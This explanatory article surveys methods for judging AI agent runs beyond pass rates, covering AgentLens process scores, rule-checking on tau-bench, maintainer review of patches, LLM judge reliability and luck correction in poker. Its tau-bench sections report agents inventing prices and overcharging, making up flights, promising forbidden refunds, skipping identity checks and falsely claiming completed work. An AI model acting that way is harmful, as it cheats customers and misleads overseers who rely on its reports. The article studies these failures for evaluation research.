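AgentLens first labels every action as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing source code), verification (running tests or checking an edit) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label can depend on earlier actions. Opening a file normally counts as exploration, but counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. Five software engineers and two language models labelled a sample of 200 actions, and AgentLens's fixed rules matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

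The program then merges several passing runs of a task into a prefix tree. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path, and the tree branches where they diverge, so every route through it is a known way to solve the task. Two passing runs are enough to build a tree, but the researchers chose five because two cover too few strategies and trees built from six or more were often too large to score. The tree never includes the run that AgentLens is scoring.

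Each run gets four marks, shown here out of 100:

- Structure measures how well the run's steps match the best-fitting route through the tree, in roughly the right order.
- Coverage is the share of all the steps in the tree that the run includes, in any order.
- Coherence is the number of forward moves, such as from exploration to implementation, divided by the number of forward and backward moves. Repeating a failed action blindly lowers it further.
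- Timing compares the mix of labels in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the tree.

A weighted average combines them:

f = 0.20 × structure + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing

The researchers chose these weights because they best distinguished passing runs from failing ones in a separate set of 278 pilot runs. In the main data, a randomly chosen passing run has a higher f than a randomly chosen failing run 76.6% of the time.

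A different score, q, sets the quality tiers and gives every passing run 10 extra points. A passing run is Ideal if its q is at least 70, Solid if between 47 and 70, and a Lucky Pass if below 47. Because q includes the outcome, the researchers use f to test how well the process predicts passing.

### Three invented runs

Suppose a shop's software rounds prices wrongly. In every reference run, the agent searched for the rounding code, edited it and ran the tests. Three new agents also pass. The direct agent takes the same three steps. The persistent agent searches, edits and tests, sees the tests fail, and repeats the cycle twice with a new search and a different edit each time. The hasty agent searches twice, makes one edit and submits it untested.

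| | Direct | Persistent | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Structure | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| Coverage | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Coherence | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Timing | 100 | 54 | 33 |
| f | 100 | 66 | 65 |

The persistent agent loses marks for structure because only three of its nine steps match the tree. It makes six forward moves and two backward ones, so its coherence is 6/8. The hasty agent never moves backward, but it is still searching when the reference runs are editing, and editing when they are testing. (The timing marks leave out a small smoothing correction.)

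The persistent and hasty agents get almost the same score, but their success probabilities could be very different. Suppose each edit has a 50% chance of working, the tests always reveal a bad one, and the persistent agent tries up to four edits. It will then pass 94% of the time, and the hasty agent 50%.

The persistent agent's score also varies from run to run. Half the time its first edit works, and the run scores 100. When it needs three edits, the run scores 66. The agent's success probability is 94% in both cases, so the lower score reflects worse luck.

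### Results from 1,136 passing runs

The data consist of 2,614 runs of OpenHands, a widely used coding scaffold, with eight models on 60 tasks. Forty-seven tasks had enough passing runs to build a tree, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. AgentLens rated 20.2% of the passes as Ideal, 69.1% as Solid and 10.7% as Lucky.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Average q of passing runs (rank) | Pass rate (rank) |
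|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 66.2 (2) | 87.9% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 67.4 (1) | 86.8% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 56.7 (6) | 77.3% (3) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 56.1 (7) | 64.6% (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 54.7 (8) | 59.9% (5) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 58.3 (5) | 45.9% (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 59.2 (4) | 42.9% (7) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 63.4 (3) | 34.9% (8) |

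All eight models change rank when q replaces the pass rate. GPT-4o moves the most, from last to third. Sahoo and colleagues warn that its third place describes only its successful runs and may partly reflect which tasks it solved. They repeated the comparison on the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once, and the order stayed the same. When they averaged q over failed runs too, GPT-4o came fourth.

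AgentLens also sorts the 122 Lucky Passes into five categories, using fixed rules and no human judgement:

| Category | Runs | Share | Average steps | Runs with no verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | 3.2 | 100% |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 34.4% | 35.6 | 40% |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | 12.1 | 44% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | 50.4 | 20% |
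| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | 15.5 | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes, and GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration, so the category partly reflects a model's habits. AgentLens flags missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but 65 of the 122 include at least one verification step, so some flagged runs did include a check.

### Why a messy pass may not be lucky

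There is some reason to link low scores with luck, because the researchers tuned the weights to predict passing, so a Lucky Pass tends to look like a failed run. But the resemblance is loose. By their count, 54.9% of failing runs scored 47 or more even without the 10 points for passing, which is higher than any Lucky Pass scored.

Some Lucky Passes are good work that differs from the reference runs. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex had to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. It found the right file, reproduced the bug with a script, fixed it and tested the fix. It scored only 37 because it covered 11.3% of the reference steps. Sahoo and colleagues class this run as divergent but valid, and leaving out that category lowers the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%. The correction may be too small, because a run goes in this category only if it fits none of the other four.

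One of the brute-force cases also looks fairly sound. GPT-5.2-Codex was fixing a misleading warning in matplotlib, a charting library. It spent four steps searching the wrong directory, then found the right one, wrote a script to reproduce the problem, made a single edit and tested it, including on edge cases. AgentLens counted 12 of the 18 steps as waste, but the record doesn't suggest that the agent found the fix by luck.

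In a case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 fixed a bug in Django, and the tests passed at step 43. It then took another 57 steps, rereading directories, and used 2.6 million tokens in total for a one-line fix. Those extra steps can't have made the success any luckier, because the fix was already working.

Ten of the 47 tasks account for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes, which suggests that features of the tasks matter as well as the agents' habits. Tests that check too little could produce this pattern, and so could a tree that misses a common solution.

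The task with the most Lucky Passes (16) involves Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. In one passing run, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code. In another, GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching without making an edit. The case studies don't explain how these runs passed. The logs may be missing an edit, or the tests may sometimes pass without one. An evaluator could check by submitting the unchanged code several times. If it passed, the environment would be at fault, however untidily the agents worked.

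The cut-off of 47 is a convention. It is close to 46.4, the score that best separated passes from failures in the pilot runs, but it does not mark a change in how lucky runs are. The Lucky share also depends on which reference runs go into the trees. When the researchers rebuilt the trees from other selections of passing runs, the share fell to 8.3%.

In further checks on the rebuilt trees, changing how similar two actions must be to count as equivalent didn't affect the Lucky share or the ranking of the models. Removing Lucky Passes from the references raised the Lucky share from 8.3% to 9.2%. The trees in these tests left out the scored model's own runs. Including those runs raised most models' scores slightly but largely preserved the ranking. The checks show that the comparison between models is fairly stable. They don't test whether a low score means a low probability of success, because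 none of them compares a run's score with the results of further attempts.

### Trial and error versus partial fixes

Brute-force convergence and incomplete implementation make up 68% of the Lucky Passes, and they call for different tests.

An agent that keeps trying until something works may be very reliable, like the persistent agent in the example, as long as it can recognise a working fix and has enough steps left. Repeated runs would show how often it succeeds. Its more obvious weakness is heavy token use. The brute-force passes averaged about 857,000 tokens, 25 times as many as the minimal and unverified ones. A tighter limit on steps or spending would probably turn some of the brute-force passes into failures.

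An agent that makes a partial fix may also pass every time, because the same thin tests will accept the same incomplete patch. Exposing this environment quirk takes stricter tests. Sahoo and colleagues attribute their 41 incomplete passes to gaps in the tests, but they infer this from the runs' low coverage of the reference steps, which averaged 16.7%. Low coverage could mean that the patch was incomplete, or that the agent reached a complete one by another route.

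*SWE-ABS* (2026) shows that partial fixes do pass benchmark tests. It adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47% had logic errors and 35% were incomplete. Stricter tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the original programmers' patch, and they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

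Running these tests on the AgentLens passes would show whether low-scoring patches fail more often than high-scoring ones. Both projects use SWE-bench Verified, so this should be possible wherever the final patches are available.

There is some evidence that seeing the steps of a run helps reviewers find faults in the result. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers looked for problems in 339 pieces of code written by agents. They found 23.0% of the known problems when they saw only the code and 25.9% when they could also see the full record of the run, though the record helped in only four of six set-ups. A version that linked important points in the record to the evidence for them raised the figure to 30.4%.

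In one of these runs, the coding agent added a feature to cattrs, a library that converts data into Python objects. It wrote that its new method would still apply any custom conversion rules a programmer had set. The reviewer read this, set a custom rule and tried the new method, which ignored the rule. The reviewer knew where to look from the record, but needed the test to show that the code was wrong.

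### Other process scores

Partial-progress scores are an older way to measure more than pass or fail. AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark covering nine kinds of task, scores agents by the sub-goals they reach. These scores can distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never got started. They are less useful for comparing successful runs, because a lucky run and a skilful one usually reach all the same sub-goals.

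Graphectory, by contrast, needs no reference solution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present it in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. It turns a run into a graph in which each distinct action is a point and the lines show the order of actions and movements between folders and files. The graph makes it easy to count loops and detect patterns such as repeated failed edits. The researchers applied it to 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, from two scaffolds with four models each.

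Failed runs usually had larger graphs with more repetition, but successful runs were often inefficient too. With Claude Sonnet 4, most measures didn't differ significantly between successful and failed runs. The model explored widely and tested its patches several times even when it succeeded. A rule that treats a long, complicated run as a sign of luck would therefore penalise a strong model for being careful.

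Run length is generally a poor guide. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), whether longer runs go with success or failure depends on whether the analysis controls for the agent or for task difficulty. Reading before editing and putting effort into validation were more consistently associated with success. But even a validation step may prove little. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) replays the checks that agents ran on their own patches to identify passing checks that couldn't have detected the bug. AgentLens labels any test run as verification, even if the test couldn't have failed.

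TrajEval compares each run with the original programmers' patch. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how many of the right files an agent opened, and how many of the right functions it read and edited. A valid fix elsewhere in the code gets a low score by design. Such fixes may be uncommon, since the successful patches changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved. But those 350 tasks were probably the easier ones.

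The results from 16,758 runs also show that an agent can take the right steps and still fail. With two of the three scaffolds, 60 to 69% of the stronger models' failed runs edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. In five failed runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the original programmers' and then broke it. All five earlier patches passed when the researchers submitted them.

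### Whether process scores predict repeat success

No published study appears to have examined whether a passing run with a low process score is less likely to succeed again or to pass stricter tests, so the available evidence is indirect.

AgentLens reports in its appendices that, across the 47 tasks, the correlation between a task's failure rate and the average score of its passing runs was 0.00. If low scores were mainly due to chance successes, passing runs should score lower on tasks that agents often fail, so this result is weak evidence against that explanation. It is weak partly because, with so few tasks, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 in either direction. Each task also has its own reference tree, so if every pass on a difficult task was chaotic, the tree would be chaotic too and the runs would match it well.

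A higher pass rate doesn't always come with a smaller share of Lucky passes either. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs and GPT-4o only 34.9%, yet AgentLens classified 18.7% of Opus 4.6's passes as Lucky and only 4.1% of GPT-4o's. This comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o may be a specialist that reliably solves about a third of the tasks.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For most tasks, a model passed either all five times or never. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 163 of its 250 runs. Of those passes, 135 (83%) came from tasks it solved every time, and the other 17% came from tasks it failed at least once. AgentLens classified only 1.0% of the same model's passes as Lucky. The scaffolds and tasks differed, but a gap this wide suggests that low process scores and passes that don't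 reliably repeat are different things.

Mehta also found that when a model submitted a patch in all five runs of a task and every patch was wrong, its runs tended to be shorter (a correlation of −0.26). The five wrong patches were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, so the model seems to have misread the problem in the same way each time. A short run can therefore be a sign of consistent failure. But the correlation is weak and may partly reflect differences between the models. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and had many such failures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 78.5 steps and had few.

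An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a better process can raise the pass rate. They selected 86 cases in which an agent's repeated runs kept showing problems, and reran the agent with a monitor that warned it about loops and missing tests. The monitor could also block a submission until the agent had validated its patch. The problems disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the success rate rose by an average of 11.9%. Part of the gain may come from the extra chance to find a mistake before submitting. The experiment covers agents whose process was already poor, and it doesn't show whether their earlier passes were lucky.

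The AgentLens data could be used to test directly whether Lucky Passes are often chance successes. Its 1,815 runs average nearly five for each pairing of model and task. For every passing run, an evaluator could calculate how many of the same model's other attempts at the same task passed. If Lucky Passes are often chance successes, this rate should be lower for them than for Solid and Ideal passes on the same task. The evaluator would need to report the five categories separately, since an untested guess may fail next time while a slow search or a partial fix may pass again.

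## Checking successful runs against rules and expert judgement

A run can resemble other successful runs and still break the rules, because the other runs may have broken them too. AgentLens would give such a run a high score. If a task has written rules, such as an airline's refund policy, an evaluator can check the run against those instead. An expert can also judge the run by unwritten standards.

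### Six further conditions for a pass

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, check customer-service agents on τ-bench against the company's rules. Under their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a pass counts only if the run also meets six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- What it told the customer about the policy was true.
- The prices, dates and other facts it reported matched what the database returned.
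- Its account of its own actions matched what it did.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

Each condition scores 1 if the run meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The gated result is the benchmark's own result multiplied by all six:

gated success = pass × policy followed × policy stated truthfully × data reported truthfully × words match actions × wishes respected × questions answered

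In symbols, with the factors in the same order:

U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_df · I_ec · I_intent · I_qf

A single violation makes the product 0. Cao and colleagues call a run with U = 1 and U′ = 0 a corrupt success.

They tested agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 also judged the runs, reading each transcript together with the policy and the task's reference information. In the table, a clean pass meets all six conditions.

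| Agent and tasks | Passes | Clean passes | Corrupt share of passes | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

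Mistral has a higher benchmark score than Kimi on retail tasks, but Kimi has more clean passes. In one of Mistral's corrupt successes, a customer wanted to upgrade a flight from basic economy to economy. The agent made up a price difference of $69, and the customer agreed to pay it from a gift card. The agent then charged $209 without asking again. The final database matched the correct result, so the run passed. In one of Kimi's corrupt successes, the agent told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m.

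Clean passes are also harder to repeat than ordinary ones. When GPT-5 passes a retail task, it would pass three more attempts in a row 73% of the time (pass^4 divided by the pass rate), but a clean pass would be followed by three more clean passes only 41% of the time. Yet GPT-5 had at least one clean pass on 87% of the retail tasks, nearly as many as the 92% it passed at least once. It can evidently follow the rules on most of these tasks, but whether it does in a given run is partly chance. Mistral had at least one clean pass on only 36% of the retail tasks, though it passed 84% at least once, so its violations look much more like a consistent weakness. Some of the variation may come from the judge, since random judging errors would also interrupt a run of four clean passes.

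### Passes caused by the simulated customer

A few of the corrupt successes exposed faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer named Sophia Taylor has a family emergency and wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. She has no insurance, so the airline's rules don't allow her to cancel or change the flight. The database should therefore be unchanged at the end of the task.

GPT-5's agent refused both requests, then offered to book her a new flight for $186. She told it to go ahead, but the model playing her put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the conversation ended before the agent could make the booking. The database did not change, and the run passed.

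The airline's rules allow new bookings, so the agent was about to do something reasonable. Doing it would have changed the database and turned the pass into a failure. (The run had a real violation as well, because the agent had tried to transfer her to a human colleague after she refused to be transferred.)

Mistral's agent passed the same task by the same accident, but gave much worse service. It promised to cancel the ticket and add a $100 voucher, although the rules allowed neither, and it made up a flight. The conversation again ended before the agent could act.

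These passes depend partly on the quirk that lets a do-nothing agent pass τ-bench's impossible tasks and partly on chance, because the timing of the marker determines whether a more active agent benefits from the quirk. Unlike the do-nothing agent's passes, they may disappear when the evaluator repeats the run. Restarting from just before the customer's last message would test this directly.

Simulated customers break their instructions in other ways much more often. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. The customer had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the passing runs. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer, a spread too wide to be due to chance alone.

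The simulated customer's most common fault was giving information before the agent had asked for it. This hardly changed how often the agent passed, but in passing runs the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it skipped some of the work that the task should test. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, used different criteria and found customer faults in 48 to 61% of passing runs with ordinary simulators, and in 34% with a simulator they designed to track the customer's goals.

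Human annotators found far fewer serious faults in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), another benchmark in the family, where only 4 of 194 runs contained a critical error by the simulated customer. They defined a critical error as one that could stop even a correct agent from succeeding, so an error that made the task easier wouldn't count. The low figure is good evidence that simulated customers rarely cause undeserved failures, but weak evidence about how often they cause undeserved passes.

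### Minor and serious violations

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules. Model judges then compare the agent's run with those rules. The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

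Many of the violations concerned the format of messages. AgentPex counted 723 violations across all the Claude runs, including failures, and 449 of them were of one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. GPT-4.1 broke this rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled a customer's two conflicting bookings but lost marks for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the instructions ban subjective comments. Only o4-mini changed accounts without checking the customer's identity, and a company would care much more about the seven times it did this than about Claude's 449 formatting violations.

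The share of runs with a violation also depends on how many rules are checked. For the airline tasks, two of AgentPex's lists contained 104 rules in total. An agent that broke each rule independently in 1% of runs would avoid any violation in only 35% of its runs. The 83% from AgentPex and the 27 to 78% from Procedure-Aware Evaluation therefore can't be compared directly.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and suggest weighting violations by risk. AgentPex uses weights, but one mistake can break rules on several of its lists and lose marks more than once. A simpler solution is to decide in advance which rules can overturn a pass. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by the coding-agent developer Cognition, describes a benchmark that works this way. A solution scores 0 if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a project's maintainers would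 reject it in review for failing. The other criteria only raise or lower the score. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%.

### Whether a broken rule means a lucky pass

Whether a corrupt success was lucky depends on how the violation affected the agent's chance of passing.

Some rule violations, such as skipping a customer's confirmation, don't affect the scored outcome, so they aren't evidence of luck. Other examples are writing to the customer while calling a tool and quoting $69 but charging $209, which is far more serious.

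Other violations risk a wrong result. AgentPex found 11 cases in which Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the required calculator. In one, Claude added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507. Sharma and colleagues ask whether skipping an unnecessary tool is a fault or a sensible shortcut. The answer depends partly on how often the shortcut leads to errors. An agent that gets 98% of such sums right will get ten in a row right 82% of the time, so a pass that needed all ten involved a little luck.

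A violation can also show that the agent couldn't do the task. A customer named Raj Sanchez asked Kimi's agent to cancel his flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent looked at three of his five bookings, but not the one he meant. It mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one and transferred him to a human. The run passed because the correct result was to cancel nothing. This quirk of the environment hid the agent's lack of skill, and the agent might well pass again in the same way.

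Some evidence links rule violations to failure. Runs that passed the benchmark averaged 70.2 out of 100 on AgentPex's score for following the output rules, while runs that failed averaged 56.9. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since a long, awkward conversation gives an agent more chances both to break a rule and to fail. Comparing runs of the same agent on the same task, with and without a particular violation, would control for task difficulty.

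### Expert review of code that passes its tests

For coding tasks, the unwritten standards are those of the project's maintainers. In August 2025, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published a *Research Update* comparing test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points, without ever seeing the tests. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

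METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the project. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

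A sample of four is too small to establish how often passing patches are usable. Even if half of all passing patches were usable, a sample of four would contain no usable ones 6% of the time. But the review suggests that most of the faults had little to do with luck. Inadequate tests, poor documentation and bad formatting were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed, so they look like consistent weaknesses of the agent.

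METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks without being told who or what had written each one. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Expert review is therefore noisy too, or stricter in a study than in ordinary work, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by measuring the AI patches against the human ones. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was still 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate on average. METR found no sign that seeing the same task several times had made the maintainers harsher or more lenient.

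The choice of standard changes estimates of what the agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate what the agents can do, but warns that the exact times require extrapolation because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

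These results don't show how many of the passes were chance successes, because a rejected patch may still pass the tests every time. They also don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected only about 20% of patches that had passed, which suggests that many of the maintainers' objections were not about how the code behaved.

### How reliable the model judges are

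Procedure-Aware Evaluation and AgentPex both use language models to find violations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that their judge had flagged and confirmed 94% of the flags for GPT-5 and Kimi, and 95% for Mistral. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of AgentPex's flags and found no false alarms.

These figures measure precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct, but not recall, the share of real violations that the judge flags. A judge that flags only blatant violations can have excellent precision and miss most of the rest. If Cao and colleagues' judge caught only half of GPT-5's corrupt successes, the true share would be about 50% of passes instead of 27%. Low recall is of some concern here because a GPT-5 judge may overlook the mistakes that GPT-5 tends to make, and reading only the flagged runs wouldn't reveal those omissions.

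Model judges can have high precision but low recall. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared such judges' verdicts with expert labels on runs by web-browsing agents. When the generative judges called a run successful, they were right 77 to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35 to 65% of the successful runs.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If three quarters of Mistral's passes were corrupt, a judge that flagged passes at random would have 75% of its flags correct. The 94% figure for GPT-5 is more impressive because most of its passes appear to be clean.

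In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether judge models could tell real successes from false ones on τ²-bench. In a false success, the agent told the customer that it had completed the task, but the database shows that it hadn't. Advani used five judge models and five ways of asking the question, and measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

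AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Suppose a judge gives three false successes scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and two real successes scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

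None of the judges in the study did that well. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the agent's last message, scored 0.64. Judges tended to believe an agent that ended with a confident claim of success, whatever had happened. A simple program trained on word counts scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the program catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the program checked but nearly half of those the judge checked. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of those runs could have caught only a little over a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC figures don't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how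 common false successes are.

Advani's result is compatible with the 94%, because the two studies tested for different things and used different measures. Cao and colleagues' judge looked for rule-breaking in runs that had passed. If an agent misquotes a fare, the real fare and the wrong one both appear in the transcript. Advani's judges had to infer whether the final database was right, and the transcript may not show that. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.48 for a judge on τ-bench, and notes that a successful run and one that left the work undone can end with the same polite hand-off.

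Cao and colleagues' judge also had the task's reference information, which probably helped. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Advani gave three of the judges the full task specification and none scored above 0.63. The measures also matter, because AUROC penalizes a judge whenever it rates a false success as less suspicious than a real one, while a hand check of flagged runs doesn't count the false successes the judge missed.

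Judges can do much better when they can see the evidence. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge agreed with people on 90.9% of runs by agents that operate phones. A phone's screen often shows whether the task is done, which may explain part of the difference.

Measuring a judge's recall requires runs with known violations, which an evaluator can create by planting faults in correct runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and planted one fault in each copy. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply read the same text as in the correct run. Its apparent recall of 34 to 76% on these faults was just the rate at which it flagged correct runs. With instructions to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults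 and none of 100 correct runs.

Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on the correct originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies. The perfect result is probably optimistic, because planted faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes. Planting a misquoted fare or an unauthorised charge in clean τ-bench runs would still give a first estimate of how many corrupt successes Cao and colleagues' judge missed.

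## Poker: subtracting luck when the odds are known

Human and model judges can disagree about how well an agent acted. In poker, an evaluator can instead correct the winnings for luck, because the deck fixes the odds of every card.

Most of this research uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages, with rounds of betting in between. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the better hand wins unless someone folds (gives up the hand). The usual unit for winnings is the big blind, a forced bet that one player makes before the cards are dealt. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

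### Why raw winnings need so many hands

One large pot can outweigh hundreds of hands of slightly better play. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation of a million hands in which each player started with 100 big blinds. The standard deviation of a single hand's result was 13 big blinds. The 95% margin of error after 5,000 hands is therefore plus or minus 36 big blinds per 100 hands. A margin of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a strong professional's usual edge, requires about 260,000 hands.

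Matches against humans have therefore been very long. In January 2017, Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. It won by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice the margin of error implied by the simulated noise level. An earlier program, Claudico, lost to professionals by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but after 80,000 hands it was only borderline statistically significant.

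### Duplicate play

In duplicate play, the players play each hand twice with the same shuffled deck, swapping seats in between, so each gets the cards the other had. Suppose agent A wins 300 chips with the better cards, and agent B wins 200 when it gets them. A is 100 chips ahead over the two hands, and better cards can't explain the lead because both agents had them once.

Players mustn't remember the first copy of a hand when they play the second. A language model can start each hand with no record of the last, but a person would recognise the cards, so a human match needs a second person to play the other copy.

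Some luck remains because good players bluff at random, so the two copies of a hand can develop differently even if the players are equally skilled. Luck from the deal can also remain when there are more than two players. Softmax runs a poker contest for language models that uses each deck twice, rotating the table half a turn in between. This swaps the cards in a two-player game, but with six players each one gets the cards of only two seats, so the luck of the deal evens out only between players who sit opposite each other.

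### Replacing what happened with the average

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, needs only one copy of each hand. At every event with known odds, it replaces the value of what happened with the average value of everything that could have happened:

corrected result = raw result + sum over events of (average value of the possible outcomes − value of the actual outcome)

In symbols, leaving out one refinement described below:

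Y = X + Σₕ [ Σₐ pₕ(a) v(h, a) − v(h, aₕ) ]

X is the number of chips won or lost. At event h, pₕ(a) is the probability of outcome a, and aₕ is the outcome that occurred. The value v estimates how many chips the player will win on average from that point. The correction uses the same idea as the outcome identity in the first section, but with estimated values instead of true ones.

Suppose two players have each bet all their chips, 100 apiece, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning when the last card comes. That player will either win 100 chips or lose 100, so the average result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60. If the player loses, the raw result is −100, the correction is 60 − (−100) = 160, and the corrected result is +60. If the player wins, the raw result is +100, the correction is 60 − 100 = −40, and the corrected result is again +60.

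The value estimates don't have to be right. If the player wins 80% of the time, the value of the actual outcome will, on average, equal the weighted average of the possible values, whatever those values are. The two parts of the correction therefore cancel over many hands. Bad estimates affect only the noise:

| Estimated value of a win and a loss | Result after a win | Result after a loss | Average | Standard deviation |
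|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +100 | −100 | +60 | 80 |
| Exact (+100 and −100) | +60 | +60 | +60 | 0 |
| Too small (+50 and −50) | +80 | −20 | +60 | 40 |
| Backwards (−100 and +100) | +140 | −260 | +60 | 160 |

Part of the +60 may come from being dealt a very good hand, and AIVAT corrects for that too. If the average deal is worth 0 and this one was worth +50, AIVAT subtracts 50, and the final score is +10.

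A player's own choices can also involve luck. If a program bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, an evaluator who knows this can correct for the luck of whether it bluffed, just as for the luck of the cards. AIVAT also averages the result over all the private hands the program could have held, given how it bet. The formula omits this refinement. Neither step works for a player whose strategy is unknown, so AIVAT makes no correction at that player's decisions.

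In the simulations by Burch and colleagues, with a big blind of 2 chips, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 26 chips to 21. The full method reduced it to 8, so a match needs only a tenth as many hands. The value estimates were crude because they came from a simplified game in which most cards were indistinguishable. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker used for research, the estimates were nearly perfect and the standard deviation fell by 99.8%.

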